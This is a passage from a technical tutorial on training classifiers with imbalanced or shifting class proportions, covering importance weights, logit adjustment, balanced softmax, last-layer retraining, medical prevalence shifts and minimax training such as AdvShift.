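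BERT is small by current standards, and it remains unclear how fast the effect fades in much larger pretrained networks. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies adapting a network by retraining only its last layer, which takes less computation. In that setting, the best weight for the rare class depended on the number of training examples as well as the class ratio, so the textbook formula for w(y) did not reliably give the best weight.

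### Why the effect fades

Take two classes, and let the margin m of an example be the logit of its correct class minus the logit of the other. When m is large, the cross-entropy loss is very nearly e^(−m). Multiplying it by a weight w gives

w × e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln w))

so a weight of 256 has the same effect as taking ln 256, or about 5.5, off the margin. This matters a good deal while margins are around 1 or 2. But once the network classifies every training example correctly, it can keep lowering the loss simply by scaling up its logits. The margins grow without limit, and a fixed handicap of 5.5 becomes negligible.

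Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, prove that when a straight boundary can separate the data, training a linear classifier converges to the boundary with the widest gap to the nearest examples, whatever the example weights. Their bound on the remaining distance from that boundary shrinks only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so going from a thousand steps to a million only halves the bound. If no straight boundary separates the data, the example weights still affect the boundary that training converges to. They prove a weaker result for neural networks, in which the smallest margin, relative to the size of the network's parameters, approaches the same maximum whatever the example weights. This result relies on assumptions that exclude some common network components.

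The theory fits the experiments fairly well. An L2 penalty stops the margins from growing indefinitely, while dropout doesn't. The theory also implies that the effect of repeating examples should fade in the same way, since a copy sits where the original does and leaves the widest gap between the classes unchanged. Collecting or dropping examples can move the boundary because it changes which points are in the training set.

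*Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) illustrates why weights help early in training, using four classes of handwritten digits, two with 100 training examples and two with 10. Without weights, the network could tell the two common classes apart by step 40, common from rare by step 150 and the two rare classes apart only at step 183. With weights, it had learned all these distinctions by about step 70. In the paper's simplified mathematical model, the model learns a distinction between common classes faster than one between rare classes by a factor of the square root of the imbalance, about 3.2 at 10:1. Weights inversely proportional to the square root of class frequency even out the speeds, but the model reaches the same final solution with or without them. The digit results are for the training images, so they show when the network fits the rare classes,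 not how well it recognises new examples of them.

### Losses that preserve the effect

If the exponential tail of cross-entropy causes the fading, a different tail might prevent it. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, use a loss that falls off roughly as 1/m^α for large margins, where α is a positive number the builder chooses. A weight then works differently:

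w / m^α = 1 / (m / w^(1/α))^α

It divides the margin by a constant factor instead of subtracting a constant, so a factor of 10 still matters when margins are in the thousands.

One experiment tested this on cats and dogs. The training set had about 4,000 cats and 400 dogs, and the test set had equal numbers of each, so guessing would score 50%.

| Training method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, no importance weights | 60.5% |
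| Cross-entropy with weights | 57.8% |
| Cross-entropy with weights, stopped early | 62.5% |
| Cross-entropy after dropping surplus cats | 58.5% |
| Polynomial loss with weights | 60.4% |
| Polynomial loss with tuned α and cubed weights | 67.3% |

The result in the last row is due in large part to tuning. Wang and colleagues searched 25 combinations of α and the power of the weights, but did no comparable search for early-stopped cross-entropy. A tuned form of logit adjustment, which adds class-dependent constants to the logits, did about as well, at 66.9%. Undersampling did no better than standard training here. Byrd and Lipton had suggested it only for sufficiently large training sets, and 400 images per class is not large.

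All these figures are also well below the 80% to 85% that Byrd and Lipton got from the same architecture with 5,000 images of each class. The training settings differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the missing dog images lowered performance by far more than any choice of loss recovered.

*Importance Tempering* (Lu, Izzo and colleagues, 2022) keeps the exponential tail but puts the class factor f inside the exponent, replacing e^(−m) with e^(−f × m), where m is the margin. A rare class with f = 0.1 needs ten times the margin of a class with f = 1 to reach the same loss, however long training lasts. The paper's theory suggests making f proportional to the square root of the class's number of examples, and a power close to one half worked best in its experiments.

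When five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes were cut to a hundredth of their size, accuracy on the worst class was 21.5% with standard training, 33.2% with importance weights and 57.2% with tempering. At a milder imbalance of 10:1, the figures were 64.3%, 71.3% and 72.7%, so importance weights achieved most of the gain that tempering did. The weights evidently had some effect even in these fully trained networks, perhaps because they are residual networks, which normally include batch normalisation.

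### Choosing between sampling, weighting and early stopping

If the builder can get more examples of the rare class, collecting them is probably the best use of the budget. Otherwise, the choice of method depends largely on whether the network will fit its training data perfectly, which the builder can see from its training accuracy. A large pretrained network trained for only a few more epochs may stop well before importance weights lose their effect. In that case, weights are a reasonable choice for mild imbalances, and resampling is better for severe ones because its batches are less noisy.

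If training accuracy approaches 100%, the simplest remedy is to stop training sooner. Wang and colleagues saved the network at intervals and kept the version with the best validation accuracy, weighted to the target proportions. This method needs enough rare examples in the validation set. With 100 dogs, a recall of 60% has a standard error of about 5 points, which is larger than most of the differences in the table above. Byrd and Lipton also note that the strength of the correction now depends on the stopping time or the L2 penalty, and they know of no principled way to set either for this purpose.

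Partly faded weights also make it harder to correct for class proportions later, because the correction formula depends on which proportions the outputs reflect. Suppose a network is trained on data with 1% disease, using weights chosen to mimic 50%, and gives an image a probability of 0.80. At a prevalence of 2%, the corrected probability is about 0.075 if the weights took full effect, as in the earlier screening example, and about 0.89 if they had no effect. Standard training on the data as they come avoids this ambiguity, which is a good reason to prefer it when the target proportions are known and correcting the output is enough.

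## Correcting the loss or the output for known class proportions

If the builder knows the class proportions where the network will be used, one constant per class is in theory enough to adjust the network to them. The builder can add the constants to the logits after training or inside the loss during training. Most researchers studying these corrections aim for equal proportions because they measure success by balanced accuracy, but the same algebra works for any target proportions.

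### Adjusting the logits after training

The prior-correction formula multiplies each class's output by π_target(y) / π_train(y). Softmax outputs are proportional to the exponentials of the logits z_y, so multiplying an output by a ratio has the same effect as adding the ratio's logarithm to the logit:

adjusted logit(y) = z_y + ln π_target(y) − ln π_train(y)

When the target proportions are equal, ln π_target(y) is the same for every class and cancels in the softmax, leaving z_y − ln π_train(y). Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues gave the method its current name in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment* (2020), though they point out that statisticians had already used it for samples with artificial class proportions.

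Suppose a network trained on 90% common and 10% rare examples gives an image a probability of 0.30 of belonging to the rare class. The rare logit minus the common one is ln(0.30/0.70) = −0.85. The adjustment adds ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20 to this difference, making it 1.35. Softmax then gives the rare class a probability of about 0.79, so the predicted class changes from common to rare.

After this adjustment, the network picks the rare class whenever its original output for that class was above 0.10, the class's share of the training data. With more classes, it picks the one with the highest ratio of original output probability to training share. By Bayes' rule, this is the class with the highest p(x given y), and Menon and colleagues show that choosing it maximizes balanced accuracy. Because p(x given y) does not depend on the class proportions, the same rule is best for balanced accuracy at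 every class mix.

### Adding the class proportions inside the loss

The second approach applies cross-entropy to z_y + ln π_train(y) instead of z_y. For an example of class y, the loss is

−ln [ π_train(y) × e^(z_y) / sum over classes k of π_train(k) × e^(z_k) ]

Ren, Yu and colleagues (2020) independently derived the same loss in *Balanced Meta-Softmax for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition* and called it balanced softmax. They use the number of examples in each class instead of the class's share of the total, which gives the same loss because the total cancels.

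It may seem odd to add ln π during training when the correction after training subtracts it. But cross-entropy is lowest when the fraction in brackets equals p_train(y given x), the class frequencies in the training data. At that point, for some c that is the same for every class,

z_y + ln π_train(y) = ln p_train(y given x) + c

z_y = ln [p_train(y given x) / π_train(y)] + c

The second line is the adjusted logit from before. When the network is in use, the builder drops ln π_train(y) and applies softmax to z_y alone, which gives probabilities for equal class proportions. In the example above, the network still fits 0.30 during training, but softmax of its own logits gives 0.79.

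For a target other than equal proportions, the term to add during training is ln π_train(y) − ln π_target(y). A network trained on 40% melanoma and intended for data with 15% needs ln(0.40/0.15) = 0.98 for melanoma and ln(0.60/0.85) = −0.35 for benign moles.

With two classes and a margin m, the loss can also be written as ln(1 + r × e^(−m)), where r is the share of the other class divided by the share of the correct one. In the 90:10 case, r is 9 for an example from the rare class, so its margin must be 2.2 higher than under standard training to reach the same loss. Menon and colleagues prefer this correction to importance weights because weights have little effect once a network fits its training data perfectly. But the correction's effect should fade for the same reason in a network trained indefinitely, because when m is large, ln(1 + 9e^(−m)) is almost exactly 9e^(−m), as the loss would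 be with a weight of 9.

At ordinary training lengths, however, the difference between class weights and balanced softmax is large. Ren and colleagues tested both on CIFAR-100-LT, a collection of small images in 100 classes, cut down so that the largest class had 100 times as many training images as the smallest. On a balanced test set, standard training scored 45.3%, class weights 42.3% and balanced softmax 50.3%.

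### How the two versions compare

Correcting the loss and correcting the output are closely related. If the last layer has an adjustable constant for each logit, training with ln π in the loss is equivalent to standard training with those constants starting at ln π instead of zero, and then correcting the output. The two methods can therefore give different results only because of the starting point and any penalty on the size of the constants. A linear classifier normally reaches the same solution from either starting point, but a deep network may not.

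Menon and colleagues found small differences between correcting the output after training and correcting the loss. Balanced accuracy on CIFAR-100-LT was 38.4% with standard training, 41.8% with the corrected output and 43.9% with the corrected loss. On their three other image datasets, the two corrections were within a percentage point of each other.

*Generalised Balanced Softmax* (Zhu, Raman and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent comparison that uses the same training setup for all the methods below. ImageNet-LT has 1,000 classes of everyday photographs with 5 to 1,280 training images each, Places-LT has 365 types of scene, and iNaturalist 2018 has 8,142 species. "Common" classes have more than 100 training images and "rare" ones fewer than 20. The figures are average recalls on the test set, in percent. The last three methods are explained later.

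| Method | ImageNet-LT, common | ImageNet-LT, rare | ImageNet-LT, all | Places-LT, all | iNaturalist, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 66.0 | 8.8 | 44.9 | 22.7 | 64.7 |
| Logit adjustment after training | 61.4 | 28.2 | 50.3 | 29.2 | 69.5 |
| Balanced softmax | 62.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 | 29.4 | 69.4 |
| Balanced softmax, tuned strength | 61.1 | 32.9 | 51.6 | 30.1 | 70.2 |
| Label-distribution-aware margins | 64.4 | 25.6 | 50.7 | 21.2 | 60.8 |
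| Last layer retrained | 61.9 | 27.0 | 49.5 | 27.7 | 68.3 |
| Last layer rescaled | 60.2 | 31.4 | 49.9 | 29.7 | 68.8 |

Either correction is far better than none, but the two differ by less than a point on each dataset. Balanced softmax varied by about 0.8 points between runs on ImageNet-LT, so a difference of that size could be due to chance.

Correction after training is therefore the sensible first choice for an existing network. It takes almost no computation, and each clinic can have its own constants. Someone training a new network anyway may gain a little from balanced softmax. Adding ln π_target to that network's logits then adjusts it from equal class proportions to any others.

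### How strong the correction should be

Both versions can multiply ln π by a strength τ. The derivation gives τ = 1. *Improved Balanced Classification with Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions* (Cortes, Mohri and Zhong, 2025) proves that at any other value, minimising the loss does not guarantee the best balanced accuracy, even with unlimited data and a completely flexible network. In experiments with limited data, however, other values often work better.

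One reason is poor calibration. Suppose a network is overconfident, and halving its logits would give correct probabilities. The correct adjustment is then z_y/2 − ln π(y), which ranks the classes in the same order as z_y − 2 ln π(y). So τ = 2 gives the right decisions, although the builder still has to halve the adjusted logits to get usable probabilities. On CIFAR-10-LT, the ten-class version of the earlier test, Menon and colleagues raised balanced accuracy from 77.4% to 80.9% by using the best τ after training. On ImageNet-LT, tuning gained only 0.1 points.

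A second reason is that a network may not absorb the exact class proportions of its training data, although it would at an exact minimum of the loss. Zhu and colleagues found that after standard training on CIFAR-100-LT, the average probability the network gave to the rare classes on the training images was about 72% below those classes' share of the training data. On ImageNet-LT, the shortfall was 13%. If the network underrates rare classes by more than their scarcity justifies, subtracting ln π won't fully correct the error.

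Zhu and colleagues therefore tuned the strength, τ, in the loss. As they raised τ from 1.1 to 1.6 on Places-LT, recall rose from 20.4% to 29.4% on the rare classes and fell from 35.5% to 31.2% on the common ones, and the average peaked at τ = 1.3. They appear to have picked this value by its accuracy on the test images, which would inflate the tuned result in the table. The gain over τ = 1 ranged from 0.03 points on the least imbalanced version of CIFAR-100-LT to 2.4 on the most imbalanced version of CIFAR-10-LT. Tuning τ requires a validation set with enough examples of the rare classes. If there are only a handful, τ = 1 is the safer setting.

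*Prior2Posterior* (2024) replaces the training proportions in the formula with those implied by the network's outputs. This improved various existing methods by 0.2 to 1.7 points on ImageNet-LT and iNaturalist.

### Weak features for rare classes

Adding a constant to a logit can move the decision boundary, but it can't help a network recognise a class with very few training examples. In the table above, logit adjustment more than triples recall on the rare classes of ImageNet-LT, but only to 28%, compared with 61% for the common classes. Class sizes are even more uneven in a dataset that Zhu and colleagues cut from the LVIS photographs, where the largest class has 50,550 training images and the smallest has one. There, balanced softmax raised recall on the rare classes only from 0.3% to 2.4%.

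The problem is mostly poor generalisation. In the Places-LT experiment, with a strength of 1.1, the network correctly labelled 83% of the rare classes' training images but only 20% of their test images. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) relates this to the correction's assumption that p(x given y) is the same in training and in use. Even if the true distribution is the same, a dozen photographs represent it poorly, and the test set contains images unlike any the network was trained on.

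On ImageNet-LT, learning better features helped more than tuning the strength of balanced softmax. Balanced softmax alone scored 51.1%, and tuning its strength added only half a percentage point. Two methods that combine ordinary balanced softmax with contrastive learning, which trains a network to place images of the same class close together in its internal representation, scored 56.2% and 56.9%.

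### Margins that depend on class size

Before logit adjustment became common, *Learning Imbalanced Datasets with Label-Distribution-Aware Margin Loss* (Cao, Wei and colleagues, 2019) proposed LDAM, a loss that gives rare classes larger margins. During training, the loss subtracts a constant γ_y from the logit of the correct class y, so that logit must exceed the others by more to reach the same loss.

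The size of γ_y comes from a theoretical bound on the test error. For a class with n_y training examples, the main term of the bound is proportional to 1 / (γ_y × √n_y). If the margins have to add up to a fixed total, the sum of these terms is smallest when its slope with respect to every margin is equal:

1 / (γ_y² × √n_y) = constant, so γ_y ∝ n_y^(−1/4)

A class with 50 images therefore gets a margin about 3.2 times as large as one with 5,000.

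For a given example, the LDAM loss uses the same margin against every competing class. In balanced softmax, by contrast, an example from a rare class needs a large extra margin against a common class but none against an equally rare one. Menon and colleagues show that the LDAM loss does not generally give the best balanced accuracy, even with unlimited data and only two classes. The bound behind LDAM assumes that the classifier can separate the training data perfectly, so it doesn't contradict this result.

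Cao and colleagues also proposed deferred re-weighting, a schedule that applies class weights only after an initial period of ordinary training. On CIFAR-10-LT, they originally reported 73.4% with margins alone and 77.0% with both margins and the schedule. Standard training scored 72.8% in Menon and colleagues' tests, so most of the improvement seems to have come from the schedule. On iNaturalist, the combination scored 68.0%, compared with 66.4% for the logit-adjusted loss.

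In the newer comparison, the margins perform nearly as well as balanced softmax on ImageNet-LT but worse than standard training on the other two datasets, so they are hard to recommend as a default.

### Retraining only the last layer

In a network that classifies images, most of the layers form a feature extractor, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and the last layer computes the logits from that list. In *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition*, Kang, Xie and colleagues (2019) tested whether class imbalance harms the feature extractor or the last layer.

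Kang and colleagues found that training on data in their natural proportions produces the best features, so the last layer is the part that needs correcting. In their method, classifier retraining, the builder first trains the whole network on the data in their natural proportions, then freezes the feature extractor and retrains the last layer on batches in which every class is equally common.

Ren and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-100-LT show why the separation matters. Balanced sampling throughout training lowered accuracy from 45.3% to 42.6%, while using it only for the last layer raised accuracy to 50.0%, almost the same as balanced softmax. The original results were also a large improvement at the time, with 41.8% accuracy on ImageNet-LT using a small network, compared with 35.6% for an earlier method called OLTR.

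Kang and colleagues also proposed a version that needs no retraining, which divides each class's last-layer weights by a power of their overall size. It relies on common classes having larger weights. Menon and colleagues found this pattern in networks trained with stochastic gradient descent with momentum, but not in those trained with Adam. Dividing the weights also can't raise a rare class with a negative logit above a class with a positive one, whereas subtracting ln π from the logits can.

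Balanced softmax has largely replaced both methods. It needs only one stage of training, and in the table it beats last-layer retraining on all three collections, although rescaling does slightly better on Places-LT. According to Zhu and colleagues, newer methods based on contrastive learning or pretrained vision-language models still correct for class imbalance in the classifier, and balanced softmax remains a popular choice.

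Cortes and colleagues propose two possible successors to the logit-adjusted loss. The first replaces its logarithm with a family of related functions, and the second is a weighted loss whose logits have a separate scale for each class. Both did better than the logit-adjusted loss in their experiments on three collections of small images, though independent comparisons would make the case stronger. Their theory favours the weighted loss when a class is very rare. The bound linking the training loss to balanced error contains a factor of at least 1/p_min for the first loss but 1/√p_min for the second, where p_min is the share of the rarest class. When that share is 0.1%, these factors are 1,000 and about 32.

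### Correcting the same imbalance twice

Methods for class imbalance can overcorrect when combined. A builder who samples the classes equally and also uses balanced softmax with the original proportions corrects for the same imbalance twice. In the 90:10 example, balanced sampling alone raises the image's predicted probability from 0.30 to the correct 0.79, and the second correction raises it to 0.97.

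*How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) tested balanced sampling combined with logit adjustment on CIFAR-100-LT. Compared with logit adjustment alone, the combination raised accuracy on the rare classes from 26.1% to 31.4% but lowered it on the common ones from 62.4% to 48.7%, and overall accuracy fell from 47.2% to 45.0%. Ren and colleagues combined balanced sampling of the last layer with balanced softmax, which lowered accuracy by 3 points on CIFAR-100-LT but raised it by about 1 point on CIFAR-10-LT. The ten-class network may have improved because it needed a correction stronger than τ = 1, and correcting through both the sampling and the loss provided one.

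To avoid the problem, π_train in the formula should be the class proportions in the training batches, after any resampling. If every batch was balanced, the network needs no further correction towards equal proportions.

### Prevalence shifts in medical images

Medical networks often need the opposite correction, from balanced classes in the development data to imbalanced classes in the clinic. Godau and colleagues studied this on their 30 classification tasks, which include X-rays, brain scans, microscope slides and images from inside the gut. Each task has two to eight classes and 1,200 to 121,583 images. They set aside 30% of each task's images and drew from these test sets with class imbalances of up to 10:1.

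Calibration grew worse as the test proportions moved away from the balanced ones. Temperature scaling, the usual remedy, divides all the logits by one number t. This can cure overconfidence, but it can't favour one class over another. Godau and colleagues instead used

adjusted logit(y) = z_y / t + b_y

and fitted t and the constants b_y on held-out labelled images, using importance weights for the target proportions. If the network's errors are limited to overconfidence, the best b_y is ln π_target(y) − ln π_train(y), up to a constant shared by all classes, so the method combines calibration with logit adjustment. The weights are less likely to fade here than when training a whole network, because a few constants can seldom fit the held-out images perfectly. This method kept the calibration error close to zero up to an imbalance of 10:1.

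On the 24 tasks with two classes, a decision threshold tuned on the development data also no longer gave the best results once the proportions changed. After recalibration, choosing the most probable class was close to optimal for accuracy. It was not optimal for the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, or for the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures the correlation between predicted and true labels. Maximising either of these requires setting a separate threshold for the new proportions.

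Even without recalibration, the networks' scores changed between the development test set and the 10:1 set. The F1 score differed by up to 0.46 and the Matthews coefficient by up to 0.32, both on scales with a maximum of 1. A developer who reports only the balanced result may therefore give a clinic a badly wrong idea of what performance to expect.

Small errors in the assumed prevalence did not change the main findings. But the researchers created each shift by resampling a single collection, so the label shift assumption held by design. They did not test the correction on data from a new hospital with different scanners or patients, and they say it is indispensable to check it on real data from the new site. The imbalances they tested were also well below those in screening, where a prevalence of 2% means an imbalance of 49:1.

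### One target at a time

A corrected network is still tuned to one set of proportions. The resulting loss in performance is easy to calculate for an artificial test by Menon and colleagues. The test has two classes, which form round clouds of points centred on (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the rare class makes up 5% of the data. If each cloud has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, the best possible boundaries perform as follows.

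| Boundary tuned to | Recall, rare class | Recall, common class | Accuracy at 5% rare | Accuracy at 50% rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% rare | 64.5% | 99.3% | 97.6% | 81.9% |
| 50% rare | 92.1% | 92.1% | 92.1% | 92.1% |

Correcting for equal proportions gains about 10 points if the classes are equally common in use, and loses about 5 if they stay as they were in training. A builder who knows the proportions at each site can avoid the loss by storing a separate set of constants for each site. If the proportions are unknown, one option is SADE, described in the survey *Deep Long-Tailed Learning* (2021). It trains several classifiers for different class mixes, including one in which the rare classes become the common ones, and learns to combine them without labels from the test data.

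The equally tuned boundary in this example has the same accuracy at every mix of classes, but only because the two clouds have the same shape. Real classes differ in difficulty and in the amount of training data. On ImageNet-LT, balanced softmax had a recall of 62% on the common classes and 29% on the rare ones, so its accuracy would fall from 51% to 29% if the test images came only from the rare classes.

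## Training for the worst class proportions in a range

Logit adjustment tunes a network to one class mix, but a builder may know only that the real mix will fall within a range. Worst-case training aims to produce the network that performs best at the least favourable mix in that range. Statisticians call this distributionally robust optimisation, and they call the range of mixes the uncertainty set.

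### Why the class errors tend to become equal

Write R_y(θ) for the error rate on class y (one minus the recall) of a network with weights θ, and U for the uncertainty set. Worst-case training aims for

minimum over θ of [ maximum over π in U of: sum over classes of π(y) × R_y(θ) ]

In practice, the algorithms below train on cross-entropy, because an error rate has no useful slope for training to follow.

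If U contains every possible mix of classes, the maximum error rate is that of the worst class, because a fixed network does worst on data made up entirely of that class. The goal without restrictions on the mix is therefore to minimize the error rate of the worst class.

With two classes, the overall error can be plotted against π, the share of the positive class. A fixed classifier's error is π times its miss rate plus (1 − π) times its false-alarm rate, so its plot is a straight line. The lowest point at each π among the lines of all possible classifiers is the lowest attainable error. These points form a concave curve, as the minimum of straight lines always does. The curve is zero at both ends, where the data contain only one class, and rises to a peak in between. The line of the classifier that is best at a given π touches the curve there and lies on or above it everywhere else.

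A sloping line is highest at one of its ends, so the lowest worst-case error over all class mixes comes from the flat line that touches the curve at its peak. A line is flat when the miss rate equals the false-alarm rate, which is why the unrestricted solution tends to equalise these two rates.

There are exceptions. If the available classifiers are too simple for the data, the curve can have a corner at its peak, where one classifier's rising line meets another's falling line. Alaiz-Rodríguez, Guerrero-Curieses and Cid-Sueiro (2007), in *Minimax Regret Classifier for Imprecise Class Distributions*, show that choosing between those two classifiers at random for each input restores a flat line, though they think a more flexible classifier is the better remedy. With many classes, an easy class can also keep an error well below the worst one, because raising it may not lower the error of any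 other class.

### What a guarantee costs

Suppose a blood test produces one number, which follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in both classes. The mean is 0 for healthy people and 2 for diseased people. The rule is to call everyone above a cut-off t diseased, so

sensitivity = Φ(2 − t) and specificity = Φ(t)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. At prevalence π, the cut-off with the highest accuracy is

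t = 1 + ½ × ln[(1 − π)/π]

| Rule tuned to | Cut-off | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy at 2% | Accuracy at 20% | Accuracy at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% diseased | 2.95 | 17.2% | 99.8% | 98.2% | 83.3% | 58.5% |
| 10% diseased | 2.10 | 46.1% | 98.2% | 97.2% | 87.8% | 72.1% |
| 20% diseased | 1.69 | 62.1% | 95.5% | 94.8% | 88.8% | 78.8% |
| 50% diseased | 1.00 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |

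The last row is the minimax rule for an unrestricted set. Its accuracy is 84.1% at every mix, and no other rule has a higher worst-case accuracy. But if only 2% of people have the disease, this rule makes about 159 mistakes per 1,000 people, whereas the rule tuned to 2% makes 18. The tuned rule's accuracy drops to 58.5% if half the people have the disease.

Now suppose the builder is confident that prevalence will be between 2% and 20%. The lowest achievable error rises with prevalence until it peaks at 50%, so 20% is the hardest case in this range, and tuning to it gives the highest guaranteed accuracy. Accuracy is then at least 88.8% across the range and reaches 94.8% at 2%. Ruling out prevalences above 20% raises the guaranteed accuracy by 4.7 points and the accuracy at 2% by 10.7 points.

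The guarantee here depends only on the upper limit of prevalence. Lowering that limit from 20% to 10% would raise the guarantee to 93.0%, but raising the lower limit from 2% to 5% would not change it. Someone designing a network to detect a rare disease should therefore put most of the forecasting effort into estimating the highest plausible prevalence.

In a two-class problem like this, the builder can do worst-case training without a special algorithm, by training a network in the standard way, calibrating it and adjusting its logits to the hardest mix in the range. The rule tuned to 20% still misses 38% of people with the disease, because accuracy gives missed cases and false alarms equal weight. A screening programme would give missed cases more weight and minimise the worst expected loss instead.

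### Regret as a reply to pessimism

Tuning to the hardest mix can waste accuracy at easier ones. In the example, the rule tuned to 20% is the best possible at 20% but falls 3.4 points short of the best at 2%. Alaiz-Rodríguez and colleagues propose minimising the largest shortfall instead, which they call the minimax regret:

regret(θ, π) = error of the network at π − lowest attainable error at π

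The regret is a straight line minus a concave curve, so it is always largest at an end of the range. For a range of 2% to 20%, the rule tuned to about 10% in the table has the smallest maximum regret. It falls 1.0 points short of the best at both ends. Compared with the rule tuned to 20%, it is 1.0 points worse at 20% and 2.4 points better at 2%.

Tuning to the middle of the range, 11%, gives almost the same result, with 97.0% at the lower end and 88.0% at the upper. Training on random mixes from the range has the same objective, so it would be a reasonable low-compute substitute for minimax regret here, though it offers no guarantee in general.

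If every mix is possible and all correct decisions have the same loss, minimax and minimax regret give the same rule. The lowest attainable error is zero when the data contain only one class, so regret equals error at both ends of the range. The two criteria can give different rules when the range is limited, as above, or when correct decisions have different losses.

Direct marketing is the clearest example of classes that differ in value. Alaiz-Rodríguez and colleagues used the records of 9,822 insurance customers, 6% of them buyers, and assumed that contacting a non-buyer costs 1 unit, contacting a buyer earns 17 and leaving somebody alone costs nothing. The worst possible mix contains no buyers, and the safe response is to contact almost nobody, which is roughly what the minimax classifier did. Its cost never exceeded 0.02 units per person, but with a population made up entirely of buyers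 it would have fallen 16.32 units per person short of the best possible result. The minimax regret classifier could cost up to 0.86 units per person but never fell more than 0.92 short. Ordinary training on balanced classes did almost as well, with a maximum shortfall of 0.99.

Limiting the range helped on their other data sets. For Australian credit applications, they assumed that the share of one class would lie between 25% and 80%. A classifier trained in the standard way fell at most 0.03 units short of the best within that range. The regret classifier that guarded against every mix fell up to 0.64 short, so preparing for mixes outside the range did far more harm than not preparing at all. Restricting it to the assumed range brought its shortfall back to 0.03. On a task with five kinds of page element, standard training had a maximum shortfall of 0.37. Guarding against every mix reduced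 this to 0.15, and guarding only against mixes within the range reduced it to 0.10.

The restricted version requires an estimate of the lowest achievable loss at each corner of the range, and errors in these estimates can change which rule looks best. *Discrete Box-Constrained Minimax Classifier for Uncertain and Imbalanced Class Proportions* also reduces pessimism by constraining the class proportions, but keeps the ordinary minimax criterion.

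### Searching for the worst mix during training

With 1,000 classes, nobody can read the hardest mix off a graph. Zhang, Menon and colleagues (2020), in *Coping with Label Shift via Distributionally Robust Optimisation*, search for it while the network trains. Their algorithm, AdvShift, keeps a running "adversarial" mix π that gives more weight to the classes with high loss. The uncertainty set contains the mixes within a radius r of the training proportions, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

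KL(π, π_train) = sum over classes of π(y) × ln[π(y) / π_train(y)]

With 1,000 equally common classes, a radius of 0.1 is enough to double the shares of about 190 classes and cut the others by roughly a quarter. The adversarial mix starts with equal shares for all classes. Each training step then goes as follows.

1. Draw an ordinary random batch and multiply each example's loss by the importance weight π(y) / π_train(y).
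2. Update the network on the weighted loss with the usual optimiser.
3. Estimate the loss of each class from the batch, replacing any value above 2 with 2.
4. If π lies outside the radius, pull it back by replacing each share with √(π(y) × π_train(y)).
5. Multiply each share by e^(η × loss of the class), where η controls the speed, and rescale the shares to add up to 100%.

Suppose there are three equally common classes with losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.7, and η is 0.5. The multipliers in step 5 are 1.11, 1.28 and 2.34, which change the shares from a third each to 23%, 27% and 49%. Their KL divergence from the training mix is 0.057. If the radius is 0.05, step 4 of the next round pulls the shares back to 28%, 31% and 41% before the new losses change them.

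The pull-back is a shortcut that avoids finding the exact nearest mix inside the radius. Finding it took Zhang and colleagues over a minute for 1,000 classes, and doing so at every step would add about 70 days to a training run of 100,000 steps. With the shortcut, training took only slightly longer than usual.

Capping the losses matters because they appear in an exponent. In a batch of a few hundred images from 1,000 classes, most classes have one example or none, so without a cap a single odd image could greatly change a class's share. Zhang and colleagues also add a small constant in the adversarial update to keep shares away from zero, where the updates become unstable. Without that constant, performance fell quickly as they increased the radius. Setting the cap too high or too low also reduced performance, though the network still did better than with standard training.

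### AdvShift on ImageNet

Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, on the full ImageNet collection, where the 1,000 classes are about equally common. Standard training gave an overall error of about 24%, but some classes had errors near 80%. Class size did not explain the difference, since the three worst classes (cassette player, maillot and water jug) had equally many training images. Balanced softmax and similar corrections depend only on class sizes, so they have almost nothing to correct here.

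The test measured a network's error on each class in the validation set, then found the class proportions within a given KL divergence that would make the network's overall error highest. ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so some classes will seem to have the highest error partly by chance. The procedure therefore tends to overstate any network's worst-case error.

Compared with standard training, AdvShift reduced the error under these adversarial mixes by about 2.5 percentage points on the validation images and about 8 on the training images. A radius of 0.1 worked best. Smaller radii helped less, and larger ones made training increasingly unstable. An earlier algorithm that minimises the worst-case loss without a radius either adapted so slowly that it resembled standard training or used such large steps that training failed.

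Zhang and colleagues also tried fixed training weights, taken from the class mixes on which the ordinary network did worst. Surprisingly, this did not reduce error on the hard classes as much as AdvShift did, and it made error on the easy classes significantly worse. They suspect that the network underfits when it has to concentrate on difficult images from the start. AdvShift gave some hard classes nearly twice the average weight early on, then gradually reduced the largest weights. This is a reason to be wary of weighting the loss for the hardest mix throughout training. The comparison did not include logit adjustment for the same mix, which might work better.

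Zhang and colleagues say that AdvShift does not fully solve the problem. The gap between training and validation results grows with the radius, so much of the extra protection is lost on new images. Even on the training images, a given radius does not produce a matching level of robustness, so a builder who sets r to 0.1 can't assume that the network is safe for every class mix within 0.1. Their convergence proof shows only that training approaches a point where the worst-case loss is nearly flat, which need not be the best point.

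Another limitation is that AdvShift clearly beat standard training on CIFAR-100 in tests using a ResNet-18 too small to fit all the training images. Zhang and colleagues warn that worst-case training has known difficulties with larger networks, and they leave the balanced case as an open question.

### When the network fits every training example

Both parts of AdvShift work less well when training accuracy approaches 100%. Byrd and Lipton found that importance weights lose their effect, and the training losses, which are near zero for every class, provide little signal for adjusting the adversarial mix. *Deep Minimax Classifiers for Imbalanced Datasets* (Choi and Seo, 2025) redesigns the method for this situation.

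Choi and Seo replace importance weights with the logit-adjusted loss, using the current adversarial class proportions as the target. They argue that this moves the decision boundary even in a network that fits its training data, although the effect should fade if training goes on indefinitely, as with balanced softmax.

The algorithm also splits the training data in two. It trains the network on one part and uses the other to measure which classes have high error, because errors on the data used for training would vanish. Once the adversarial class proportions have settled, it merges the parts and fine-tunes the network on all the data.

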